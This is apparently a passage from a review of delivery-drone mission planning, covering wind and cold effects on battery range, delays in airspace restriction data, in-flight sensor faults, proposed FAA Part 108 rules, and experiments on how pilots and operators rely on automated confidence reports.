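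*Towards Fully Environment-Aware UAVs* (2017) adapted weather forecasts to hilly terrain and compared them with wind measurements from a lidar on the ground. In one comparison, the initial wind field reduced the error in horizontal wind by 31% relative to assuming no wind, and the version adapted to the terrain reduced it by 41%. For vertical wind, assuming zero gave the smallest error. Adding a forecast to a planner can therefore improve its estimate of horizontal wind while making its estimate of vertical wind worse.

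The study divides each vertical error by the rate at which the aircraft can climb or sink, which shows how much the error matters to that aircraft. If a drone can climb at 2 metres per second and meets an unpredicted downdraught of 3 metres per second, the scaled error is 3/2 = 1.5. Any value above 1 means danger, and this drone would lose a metre of height every second even at its maximum climb rate.

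There is less public data on wind between buildings at the heights where drones fly. *U3DWind* (2026), which introduces a dataset of low-altitude urban wind, reports that most public datasets cover pedestrian comfort or the airflow around single buildings. Planners also often use average wind, which can hide gusts. If gusts of 5 metres per second push a drone alternately left and right, the average side wind is zero, but the drone has to correct for every gust. *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace* (2026) cites simulations of an aircraft in wing-borne flight in which average wind fields underpredicted its sideways movement and the work its control surfaces had to do.

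### How wind and cold use up a battery

Errors in the wind forecast become errors in the energy estimate, and near the limit of the battery they grow quickly. Take Li and colleagues' simulated drone, which flies at 12 metres per second through the air and draws 180 watts, and give it an invented 60 watt-hour battery. The customer is 3 km away, and the planner requires a reserve of 20%, or 12 watt-hours, at the end. Leaving out takeoff, hovering and landing, the energy for a round trip with wind along the route is

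E = P × D / (v − w) + P × D / (v + w) = 2PDv / (v² − w²)

where P is the power, D the distance to the customer, v the speed through the air and w the wind speed. In still air, each leg takes 250 seconds and the trip uses 25 watt-hours. With a wind of 8 metres per second, the drone covers the ground at 4 metres per second in one direction and 20 in the other. The legs take 750 and 150 seconds, and the trip uses 45 watt-hours. The tailwind saves 5 watt-hours, but the headwind costs an extra 25, because the drone spends much longer flying against the wind than with it.

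| Wind (m/s) | Energy for the trip (Wh) | Charge left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 58% | Go |
| 4 | 28.1 | 53% | Go |
| 8 | 45.0 | 25% | Go |
| 9 | 57.1 | 5% | No-go |
| 10 | 81.8 | None | Cannot finish |

The wind limit for this trip is about 8.3 metres per second. If the planner checks the wind against the manual's limit of 10 metres per second and separately calculates the energy for still air, a flight in a wind of 10 metres per second passes both checks, but the drone can't get home.

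Rounding in the wind forecast can be enough to change the outcome of a flight. A forecast of 30 km/h, rounded to the nearest 5 km/h, can mean anything between 27.5 and 32.5 km/h, or 7.6 to 9.0 metres per second. The drone lands with 30% of its charge at the lower end of that range and 4% at the upper end.

An unbiased forecast does not solve this problem either. Suppose the forecast is 8 metres per second and the real wind is equally likely to be 7 or 9. The two trips use 37.9 and 57.1 watt-hours, an average of 47.5. The planner's estimate of 45 is too low because an extra metre per second of wind adds more to energy use than one metre per second less saves. More importantly, half of the flights use some of the reserve. To allow for a wind of 9, the operator would need a battery of about 69 watt-hours or have to limit deliveries to customers within about 2.5 km.

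The wind direction on the outward leg determines how early the battery shortfall can be detected. If the drone flies out with a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it reaches the customer with 89% of its charge, more than the 79% that a still-air model predicts, so a low-battery alarm would not sound. But the return leg needs 75 watt-hours and the drone has 53, so it runs out of power almost 900 metres from home. If the drone monitored its battery drain, the surprise index would flag the unusually slow drain, but a new simulation that still assumed calm air would predict an easy return. With the headwind on the outward leg, the drone would use far more charge than expected from the start and could turn back.

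This calculation treats power as constant. A real multirotor's power changes with its speed, and a good planner would fly faster into a headwind if that saved energy overall. Accounting for this would change the figures in the table, but any drone would still make less progress as the headwind approached its maximum airspeed.

Cold reduces the energy a drone can use. Lithium batteries deliver current less easily at low temperatures, so the voltage drops further when the motors draw power, and the drone may have to land with charge still in the battery. Kucharczyk, Hugenholtz and colleagues, who took part in the flyability study, write that cold greatly reduces battery performance. Suppose a cold morning cuts the usable energy from 60 to 48 watt-hours. In still air, the drone would finish with 23 watt-hours, comfortably above the reserve. At normal temperature in a wind of 8 metres per second,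 it would finish with 15, which is also enough. In cold and wind together it would finish with 3, but a planner that tests each condition separately would approve the flight.

### How restrictions reach the software

An airspace restriction begins as a legal notice. Before a planner can compare it with a route, someone has to turn it into a shape on a map with minimum and maximum heights and start and end times, and the software has to download the result. A stored map usually works for permanent zones around airports because they rarely change. Temporary restrictions can start soon after publication, and each step adds delay.

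Suppose an app downloads airspace restrictions every hour on the hour. At 14:10 the authorities announce that they will close an area to drones from 14:30 so that firefighting aircraft can use it. A pilot runs the check at 14:20, gets a "go" and starts a 40-minute flight through the area. The app has applied its rules correctly to the data from 14:00, but the flight could become illegal at 14:30, and the app won't download the closure until 15:00, when the flight ends.

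More frequent downloads would have caught this closure before takeoff. They would not help with a notice issued at 14:25, unless the software also kept checking during the flight and had a safe route out of the area. No download schedule helps if nobody produces a map file, as happened with the Texas stadium restriction in 2018.

Near many US airports, a drone pilot can get automatic permission through an app to fly below a height that the FAA has set in advance. This permission doesn't override a temporary restriction over the same place, so an app could show a valid authorisation for a flight that the restriction makes illegal. A planner has to check authorisations and restrictions separately and require the flight to pass both checks.

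Wind can also cause a regulatory problem if it pushes a drone off course, Guillaume Catry, the founder of the Swiss drone-testing company WindShape, told Wadlow of *Aerospace Testing International*. If a route runs 20 metres from a closed zone and a gust moves the drone towards it at 3 metres per second, the drone crosses the boundary within seven seconds. The planner therefore needs a margin around the zone that grows with the wind.

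### Why a prohibited flight should be a hard stop

Some planners might combine their checks into a single score. Suppose one gives weather 0.95, battery 0.98, sensors 0.97 and airspace 0, because a closure covers the route. With weights of 30% for each of the first three and 10% for airspace, the total is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.87

An operator who flies whenever the score is above 80% would launch. Good weather can offset closed airspace in the score, but neither good weather nor spare battery makes a prohibited flight legal. A known closure should therefore block the launch before the software calculates any score.

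Giving airspace a larger weight would only change how high the other scores must be for the drone to take off. Multiplying the scores works better because a zero for airspace makes the product zero, but the software has to enter zero when the airspace is closed. If it enters 0.9 because the area is open on 90% of days, and the other scores multiply to 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the drone still takes off.

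Sometimes the planner can't determine whether the airspace is open, for example because it can't reach the notice service. The software should then show the airspace as "unknown" rather than "closed", so the pilot knows to call or check another source. Defaulting to "open" would hide the problem. A probability can help in deciding which customers to schedule, but the operator still needs a definite answer before launch.

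The main argument against hard stops is that they can block permitted flights. The software may still store a restriction after it has ended, as in the El Paso example, or an emergency service may have permission to enter a zone that is closed to everyone else. Both problems can be solved without removing the stop. The software can give each restriction an end time and recheck it before every flight, and an authorized person can record an exemption for a particular drone, place and time.

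A hard stop is simpler before takeoff than in the air. If a restriction appears while the drone is over a motorway, landing immediately could be more dangerous than flying on for 30 seconds. The software then needs to choose the safest way out of the zone, given the remaining battery charge and the wind.

### Sensor faults that begin after the check

Pre-flight checks test the sensors at one time and place. A GPS receiver may have a clear view of the sky at the launch site and then lose satellites between tall buildings, where some signals also arrive late after bouncing off walls. Deliberate interference can be just as local. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, and the receiver usually loses its position, which software can detect. *Spoofing* imitates the satellite signals, so the receiver may report a strong signal and a precise but wrong position.

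Space weather is one source of interference that planners can look up in advance. Storms in the Earth's magnetic field can disturb satellite positioning, the compass and radio links. ASTM International's weather standard includes the K-index, a scale from 0 to 9 for the strength of these storms, and notes possible effects on communications and GPS accuracy above 3. But the planetary version of the index is one number for the whole Earth. A planner could correctly show a K-index of 1 and a strong signal at launch, and still have no information about a jammer near the customer.

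Amazon found a problem with its drones' altitude sensors only after it began flying in the desert around Phoenix. Dust could interfere with the readings, and in extremely rare cases a drone might have received a wrong height above the ground. The company says this never caused a safety issue in its operations, but it paused the whole fleet while it made changes. It had already flown 5,166 test flights totaling 1,300 hours. How much those flights could reveal about dust depends on how many of the hours were dusty.

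The conditions that cause a fault may also be absent at launch. Prime Air's drone hovers about 12 feet above the ground to drop a parcel, and its propellers could raise dust that was not present at its base. A sensor check at the base would then correctly pass, but the sensor would give a wrong reading a few minutes later.

A simple model gives an idea of how much risk a pre-flight check leaves. Suppose serious sensor faults begin at random, on average once in 500 flight hours, and the check finds every fault already present. The chance that a new one begins during a flight of t hours is

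1 − e^(−t/500)

which is 0.1% for half an hour. The check can't reduce this figure, however thorough it is. If dust raises the rate to one fault in 10 hours, the chance for the same flight is about 5%. A planner that used the fleet's usual rate would report 99.9% for this part of the mission, when the true figure was 95%.

The drone therefore needs to keep checking its sensors after takeoff and have a plan for a failure. FLYING describes how Prime Air's drone is meant to find a clear spot and land if it meets unexpected weather or obstacles or, in rare cases, if several systems fail. The drone has to know its height to land, so a plan like this needs a second source of altitude data that dust does not affect in the same way.

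### What rules and standards cover

The think tank CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones in the United States can't fly beyond the pilot's sight without an individual waiver. The FAA proposed new rules for these flights, called Part 108, in August 2025. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version went to a White House office for review on 10 July 2026 and that the law gives the FAA until 7 December to issue it. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that its contents were not yet public. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transportation official as saying that the final rule will closely follow what is already public, so the proposal is a reasonable but uncertain guide.

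The table compares the proposed Part 108 with ASTM International's weather standard. The Part 108 entries come from the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* and, for equipment, from *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary (Nilsson, 2025).

| Part of the planning process | Proposed Part 108 | ASTM weather standard |
|---|---|---|
| Weather measurements | General duty to identify and mitigate hazards | Accuracy levels and reporting intervals |
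| Weather forecasts | The same general duty | Excluded |
| Airspace restrictions | Operators must know the restrictions on the route and review official notices | Not covered |
| Equipment | No flight with a known or suspected deficiency | Not covered |
| Confidence or feasibility score | Not mentioned in the FAA's summary | Not covered |

Both documents are mainly about inputs. The FAA's summary covers only the highlights of a proposal of more than 700 pages, so the full text may include more on weather. Even so, a duty to mitigate hazards leaves the operator to decide how accurate a forecast has to be. The equipment rule would ground a drone with an altitude sensor the operator suspects is faulty, but it can't prevent a flight with a fault that nobody suspects or that begins after takeoff.

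The ASTM standard is more exact about measurements. Its 2023 edition sorts weather data into three tiers. In the most accurate tier, on-site instruments report every 2 minutes, and remote or derived measurements arrive every 15 minutes. Each report in that tier must be labelled with its accuracy, which a planner could use to set its safety margin. The standard allows for further tiers for cities and other high-risk areas, and later revisions may address updraughts and downdraughts.

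The 2024 edition of the ASTM International standard still excludes forecasts. This is a serious gap for planning, because a measurement describes the wind now, but the drone will be in the air for the next half hour. The standard also applies to the companies that supply weather data, so a supplier would still meet it if a planner received a report with a clear accuracy label, discarded the label and showed the pilot a bare 95%. For satellite positioning, ASTM International's *Subcommittee F38.02 on Flight Operations* lists a separate 2025 standard on assuring a drone's position, navigation and timing.

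Part 108 could make data services more consistent. Operators would use automated data providers, whose services would need FAA approval and have to follow industry standards. Their main purpose is to keep aircraft apart, but DRONELIFE, a trade publication, says these providers could also monitor weather and airspace. An operator could act as its own provider if it met the criteria, so the same company might supply the data, calculate the score and decide whether to fly.

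The proposal would also produce records that researchers could use. Operators would log the date, time, duration and path of each flight, along with mechanical issues. They would report unplanned landings, losses of control, failures of a data service, and malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorised areas. If a drone entered a closed area because of an old map, that might not count as a malfunction, so some airspace errors could go unreported. The FAA's list of records also leaves out the forecast the planner used and the score it gave. An investigator could look up the weather for each flight afterwards, but could not tell from these records whether the flights a planner scored at 95% succeeded 95% of the time.

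## Experiments on how people use confidence reports

Even a complete log of scores and outcomes would not record how the pilot used each score. A pilot who launches after reading "95%" may have checked the wind first or assumed the planner had already checked it. In an experiment, researchers know what is wrong with the machine's advice and can record what people look at before accepting it.

### A route planner that treated forecasts as certain

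One close test of an incomplete model comes from airline flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing a flight's route after takeoff. The tool calculated fuel and arrival time for any route, and it displayed the current weather and a one-hour forecast. When it searched for a route by itself, it assumed the forecast was correct and did not account for the possibility that a storm would move somewhere other than predicted.

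The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions of the tool:

- In the *sketching* version, the pilot drew a route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in the fuel and times.
- In the *on-request* version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
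- In the *automatic* version, the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case, with no turbulence or precipitation in the forecast along the way.

All 30 pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice.

| Flight | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
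| Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, close to a storm but acceptable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm, the faster side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | A poor route between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm, the computer's side | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues chose the Cheyenne flight because the computer's automatic suggestion was bad. It routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, where summer storms are known to be volatile, and the two could have merged. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start accepted it. One of the ten who only sketched routes, with no suggestion from the computer, chose the same one.

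An earlier report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, makes the stronger claim that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were four pilots and one. According to a chi-square test on the three groups, differences at least this large would occur about 30% of the time even if the design had no effect. A study would need about 32 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true acceptance rates of 10% and 40%.

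The Portland flight gives firmer evidence that a suggestion changes what people choose. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, compared with two of the sketchers. The difference between the groups would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time. Six sketchers flew further north to leave more room around the storm. However, all of these routes were reasonable, so the result doesn't show that the computer's suggestion did any harm.

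### How the pilots came to accept a poor route

Some of the pilots who took the bad route had considered alternatives first. In the automatic group, nine of the ten worked out routes on more than one side of the Cheyenne storms, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the on-request group. Several pilots drew a western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes near its end. With no other option in mind, they went back to the computer's eastern route. Their mistake was to rule out one route for a single flaw without considering what would happen on the other if the forecast was wrong. One of them later told the researchers that he preferred the western route.

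All the pilots planning the Portland flight had access to the same weather data, but the way they planned affected what they noticed. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg in turn, and at one navigation point the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Seeing this on a magnified map led them to wonder aloud whether the storm might move further north. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where the gap between the route and the storm looked fine.

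Layton and colleagues therefore object to "over-reliance" as an explanation, because a designer can't tell from the word what to change. They admit to a similar oversight. They had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast errors, but they didn't foresee it would matter on the Portland flight. They also found no apparent link between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience.

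Without computer-generated routes, some sketchers chose poor ones, so removing the computer's suggestion would have replaced some bad decisions with others. On the Oakland flight, four sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the wind map. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketcher went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the more reasonable western route.

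*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on both groups and concluded that an early suggestion can influence both how people assess the situation and how they judge the alternatives. This matters for drones because many planning tools show a verdict before the pilot has looked at the weather.

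The tool never displayed a probability, so the experiments are evidence about how people respond to recommendations from an incomplete model. People might respond differently to a number. The pilots might have been more careful if the tool had shown 70%, and even more of them might have taken the bad route if it had shown 99%.

### Robots that reported good or bad confidence

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested confidence reports directly, but in a much simpler setting. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves, switch between the two at any time, or abort the task. A crater ended the task in failure, and debris temporarily made the robot's automatic steering inaccurate. The map showed only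 the robot's immediate surroundings and explored areas, so participants could not check a report against the terrain ahead.

Before some tasks but not others, participants saw a report that rated the robot's confidence in reaching the goal with one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the report came from 100 simulations of the task, using the outcome assessment that the same research group later applied to aircraft. For others, the software picked a label at random. Conlon and colleagues also gave some participants a robot that followed a good driving policy and others a robot that chose its moves at random half the time. Participants did not know which kind of report or robot they had.

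Teams failed less often with simulation-based reports than with no report, though the effect was modest. Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), but the usual formula gives about 0.15 from their published test result. The result is also less certain than it appears, because each participant did several tasks and the test treats them as independent.

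Participants who saw a report had fewer failures but also aborted more tasks, so the number of robots that arrived did not necessarily rise. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the report gave participants an idea of how difficult the task was. For a delivery drone, aborting a mission is much better than crashing, but the parcel is still not delivered.

Confidence reports had little effect on how much people said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability were slightly higher with simulation-based reports than with no reports, but neither difference was statistically significant. Good driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that participants based their answers on the robot's driving and did not consider how well it judged itself.

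Reports did affect what people did. To measure this, the researchers calculated

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant 10, the result is 20/40 = 0.5. The value ranges from −1, when the participant does all the driving, to 1, when the robot does. Participants steered more after "bad" or "very bad" reports and let the robot drive more after better ones. Conlon and colleagues also saw that participants tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Their published test combines random and simulation-based reports, so it doesn't show how strong this tendency was for random reports alone.

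The pay rules influenced these choices. A participant started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual move. Steering the robot by hand for 30 squares lost as many points as giving up. Letting the robot drive the whole way was better than either unless its chance of failure was above 60%, but taking over for five squares near a crater lost only half a point. It was therefore sensible to trust a "good" report and watch the map closely. A real operator faces different penalties and may have no safe moment to take over.

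An earlier trial by Israelsen also suggests that confidence reports help. Conlon and colleagues describe its results as preliminary but promising, saying that both trust and performance improved when people supervised a robot that reported its self-confidence.

### Wrong reports and omitted factors

Experiments with random confidence reports test what happens when a machine is bad at judging itself, but leaving out a factor such as wind causes a different kind of error. A random report can be too high or too low on any task. A planner that ignores wind is roughly right on calm days and much too optimistic on windy ones. Because most of its reports agree with what the operator sees, the wrong ones are harder to suspect.

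An operator's ability to notice a misleading report also depends on how many flights they see. Participants in the robot experiment did about eight tasks each, which gave them little chance to notice that the reports were random. An operator who watches the invented fleet make four windy flights, each with an 83% chance of success, has a 47% chance of seeing no failures. Even after a failure, the operator would have to attribute it to the wind rather than to the one failure in 20 flights that the report allows for.

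The confidence reports in the robot experiment may have accidentally left out a factor. Conlon and colleagues say that the simulations behind the reports used the robot's good driving policy. If the same simulations were used for the robots that made half their moves at random, those reports left out the robots' main fault and would have been too optimistic. Comparing these robots with the well-driven ones, on tasks with the same report, would show whether participants noticed the fault and took over, but the published results don't separate this group.

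A more direct test would give two groups of operators the same flights on the same windy days. Only one group's planner would include the wind, but both groups could look it up. Any extra failures in the group whose planner left out the wind would measure the harm from the omission, and a record of who looked up the wind would help explain that harm. The flight-planning experiment came close to this, but none of its three versions of the tool allowed for forecast errors. It compared ways of presenting the computer's help, so it could not measure what would have happened with a planner that did allow for them.

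### Why people rely on a machine too much

A confidence score may seem to cover more than it does because people judge machines as they judge each other. Israelsen and colleagues argue that people are used to inferring what another person can do from limited observation, and that this skill doesn't transfer to machines, which succeed and fail in different ways from humans. For example, a person who could calculate a delivery's battery use to the nearest watt-hour would probably also notice a gale outside, but a planner can do the calculation without being able to detect the gale.

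The flight-planning experiment is consistent with this explanation. One pilot in the on-request group asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation on the Portland flight, checked that the fuel and time were good, and accepted it. Layton and colleagues found no evidence that he considered the uncertainty in the storm's movement. He may have believed that the computer had allowed for it, or he may not have thought about it. A statement of what the planner leaves out would correct a false belief, but a pilot who never thinks about the uncertainty needs a display that draws his attention to it. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking participants to list what they think a recommendation takes into account.

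Workload is a weaker explanation for the pilots' mistakes. Their session lasted three hours, about half of it training, which left an average of about 22 minutes per flight, and they were not flying an aircraft at the time. Most of the automatic group compared several routes, yet four still chose the poor one on the Cheyenne flight.

Commercial operators may have much less time. If one person supervises 20 drones, each making half-hour flights one after another, there are 40 launches an hour, which leaves 90 seconds to check the wind, the airspace and the cameras for each. An operator might rely on the displayed score despite knowing that it leaves out the wind. In that case, explaining the score better would not help, but an automatic wind check or fewer drones per operator would. Neither the pilot experiment nor the robot experiment varied the time available, so they can't show how much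 difference it makes.

Past success may also have made pilots in the automatic group more willing to accept the computer's suggestion on the Cheyenne flight. They had received good suggestions on the two earlier flights, where 19 of their 20 decisions followed the computer's route or its side of the storm. Because everyone saw the flights in the same order, the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the display.

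Similarly, an operator who starts with the invented fleet on 20 calm days has about a two-in-three chance of seeing every flight succeed. Such a run encourages reliance, but the operator learns almost nothing from it about wind.

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, directly varied a simulated self-driving car's past success. They showed 42 university students short videos of the car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck or a pedestrian. Half of the students first saw ten videos in which the car coped, and the other half saw ten in which it failed. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, of which one, four or six ended in failure. Each student completed three sessions, one at each of these failure rates. The car never displayed a confidence score, so students had to judge its reliability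 from what they saw.

The students' stated trust adjusted quickly. After ten successes, it averaged about 5.3 to 5.5 out of 7. In the sessions with four or six failures, it had fallen to about 4.4 by the first of the new videos. Over all 20 videos, average trust depended on the car's accuracy and did not differ significantly between the two groups. The groups did differ on two of the six questions in that average: whether students trusted the automation in that situation, and whether the car had made an unsafe judgement.

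The effect on the students' decisions seemed to last longer. Each video paused for nine seconds before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. Those who started with ten successes had higher "agreement" with the car than those who started with ten failures. The difference was statistically significant at 95% and 70% accuracy and just short of significance at 80%. Ayoub and colleagues interpret the higher agreement as greater reliance on the car.

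However, their definition of agreement also includes cases where a student chose to take over just before the car crashed, so it measures how often students correctly predicted whether the car would cope. Most of the 20 videos ended well, so students inclined to trust the car were right more often. The result may reflect unnecessary takeovers after ten failures more than over-trust after ten successes.

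Weather also makes the result harder to interpret, because the car failed only in bad weather and only three of the successful scenarios included any. At 70% accuracy, a student who never took over would have been right in 14 of the 20 videos, while one who took over whenever the weather was bad would have been right in at least 17. The second strategy would work about as well at every accuracy level, which might explain why agreement didn't change with the car's accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that the weather may have biased the students. This possible bias is relevant to research on omitted factors because it would mean that people can use visible weather to judge when a machine will fail. However, watching a video on a computer is very different from driving, and a remote drone operator may not be able to see the weather at all.

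A driving experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, which Ayoub and colleagues describe, gives clearer evidence about how past success affects trust. For some participants, the car never asked them to take over on the first drive. Their trust did not fall when it did ask on the second drive.

### When people rely on a machine too little

In the video experiment, trust took longer to recover after a run of failures than to fall after a run of successes. Students who had seen ten failures needed about four more videos to adjust to the car's new performance, compared with about two for those who had seen ten successes. They also changed their minds more often after seeing what the car did. A drone operator who has just lost several aircraft in high winds might cancel flights on the following calm days, even if the planner's report for those days was accurate.

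Trust may also depend on what people think caused a failure. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which trust fell more after problems inside the car, such as a sensor error, than after external ones, such as a roadblock. If drone operators react the same way, a crash they blame on the wind might not make them doubt the planner, even though the planner should have accounted for wind. They could then keep relying on its incomplete confidence score.

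Warnings can also reduce trust in a system that is working as intended. Hergeth and colleagues, as cited by Ayoub and colleagues, found that trust fell sharply after a car first asked the driver to take over, then rose between the first request and the eighth. An operator might see the first "wind unknown" message as a sign that a new planner is unreliable and switch to an older one that never mentions the wind, in which case the warning would have made matters worse.

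False warnings have a cost even if operators obey them. Suppose the invented fleet's operator gets warnings that catch every windy day but also appear on a share f of calm days, and stays on the ground each time. At the earlier payoffs of 1 unit per success and −9 per failure, the fleet earns

0.64 × (1 − f)

units per scheduled flight, compared with 0.50 if it flies every day without warnings. The warnings lose money once they ground more than about 22% of calm flights. An operator who then starts to ignore them all is back at 0.50 and has lost the protection on windy days.

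In the robot experiment, some participants continued to let the robot drive after "bad" or "very bad" reports, though much less often than after good ones. Conlon and colleagues suggest this might reflect a bias towards automation. The pay rules could also explain it, because a participant could save points by letting the robot drive most of the way and taking over only near a crater. A record of who was driving doesn't show whether a participant ignored the warning or read it and watched more carefully. Eye-tracking, or asking participants during the task about the last report, could help distinguish the two.

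People's reports of trust are not reliable evidence of how they will use a machine. Israelsen and Ahmed cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match it. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore recommend that designers aim to change what users do with a machine. For a drone planner, that would mean measuring how often operators launch when they should stay on the ground and how often they cancel flights that would have succeeded. A survey that found high trust in the planner could not show whether operators were using it safely.

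### One number, listed assumptions or separate indicators

None of the pilot, robot or video experiments compared the main ways to display a feasibility score, but some of their results are relevant to each option. The table uses an imagined drone on a windy day as its example.

| Display | What the operator still has to do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "95%" | Work out what the figure covers | Participants in the robot experiment tended to follow a single report whether or not it was accurate |
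| "95% if wind is below 8 m/s and no new restriction applies" | Check each assumption | Pilots accepted routes with stated limits that didn't mention forecast errors |
| "Battery 95%, wind over limit, airspace unknown, camera clear" | Look at every indicator and understand it | Some pilots overlooked the wind map or misread the time of the weather display |

A single number or label is quick to read and affects how people act, which helps if the number or label is accurate. In the robot experiment, participants couldn't see far ahead, so following the report was often the best they could do. The same display would be riskier with a planner that leaves out the wind, because it gives the operator no reason to check the wind.

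Listing a system's assumptions helps the operator check them only if the list includes the right ones. Pilots in the automatic group heard that the computer had based its route on "constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation". This description matched the forecast, but it omitted that the computer treated the forecast as certain, and that assumption made the Cheyenne route dangerous. Designers can list only the assumptions they know they have made, and Layton and colleagues had overlooked the importance of this one on the Portland flight.

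Operators also have to act on the list. If a line about wind led the invented fleet's operator to check the weather and cancel flights on half of the windy days, the fleet would earn 0.57 units per scheduled flight, halfway between the 0.50 from flying every day and the 0.64 from a reliable wind check. A planner with live wind data could make the check itself, leaving the operator to handle assumptions that software cannot test.

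Describing a system's limits won't necessarily make people more cautious. Beggiato and colleagues, cited by Ayoub and colleagues, found that participants' trust in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, increased when they received a description of what it could and couldn't do. More trust may be appropriate if the system is good, since people who know its limits can use it more confidently within them. But a company can't assume that a list of exclusions will offset the effect of a large "95%".

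Separate indicators keep a good battery estimate from hiding a bad wind reading, and they can mark a missing value as "unknown". But people may not look at them or understand them. In the flight-planning tool, some pilots looked at forecast weather while planning the first part of a flight, when they should have used current weather, and seemed unaware of which display they had open. Some pilots also couldn't tell the wind's strength or direction from the wind charts. Layton and colleagues conclude that labels for current and forecast weather have to be very prominent, and that designers should combine information people need for the same decision.

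For a drone planner, this would favour an indicator that shows how the wind affects the flight over one that shows only the wind speed. In the earlier battery example, the drone lands with 25% of its charge in a wind of 8 metres per second and 5% in a wind of 9. A display that put these two results side by side would show the operator how little forecast error the flight can tolerate, which neither a "go" nor a correct wind reading of 8 would show.

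Layton and colleagues propose a similar comparison for airline routes. The computer could find the best route on each side of a storm and leave the choice to the pilot, who would then have to look at the weather to decide. It could also warn of a developing storm near a suggested route, or not suggest that route at all. They caution that pilots might still consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one. They also suggest having a second person check the plan, for example by showing the flight crew a dispatcher's proposed route. This works best if the second person examines the weather before seeing the proposed route, because seeing the route first could influence both people in the same way.

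Displays may also need to suit the person using them. Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish *telling*, where every user gets the same information, from *tutoring*, where the information adapts to the user's experience and helps them learn when to trust the machine. A pilot who can't read a wind chart might need an explanation of the headwind on the return leg, while an experienced pilot might find the same message distracting. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Okamura and colleagues in which simple cues, shown when participants seemed to need them, helped people adjust their trust when they trusted a system too much. A planner might show such a cue if an operator launched several times without opening the wind forecast.

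All of these displays can go out of date during a flight. Participants in the robot experiment saw one report before each short task, and Conlon and colleagues warn that such a report could quickly become stale on longer or more complex tasks and lead people to push a machine beyond its limits. An indicator that showed "wind within limits" at launch should therefore show the time of the reading and change to "unknown" if the data stops arriving.

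## Road investigations of Tesla and Waymo

Investigators reconstruct a crash on a public road from vehicle logs, crash reports and the manufacturer's answers. These records can show what the car detected, how it moved and which alerts it gave the driver. They rarely include a published confidence score, so anyone who calls the software overconfident is usually inferring this from the car's behaviour.

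The inference is weak because different faults can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a car drives into low sun at full speed and hits a stopped vehicle. The table lists four ways its degradation detection might have failed.

| What happened in the software | What the driver saw | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The check never registered the glare | No alert | The check's score during the approach |
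| It registered the glare, but the score didn't reach the alert threshold | No alert | The score and the threshold |
| It logged the problem without alerting the driver | No alert | Internal alerts as well as those on the screen |
| It alerted the driver too late | An alert just before impact | The time of each step |

If the check missed the glare, "overconfident" is a fair description. If the score fell short of the threshold, it may still have been accurate, and the fault may lie with engineers who set the threshold high to avoid false alarms. An outsider who knows only that the driver saw no alert can't tell which happened.

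Sometimes it isn't clear whether a car's driving software was on during a crash. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the software engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). After a fatal crash in Missouri, Tesla's filing confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the public version had redactions, according to Lambert's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (2026).

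### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

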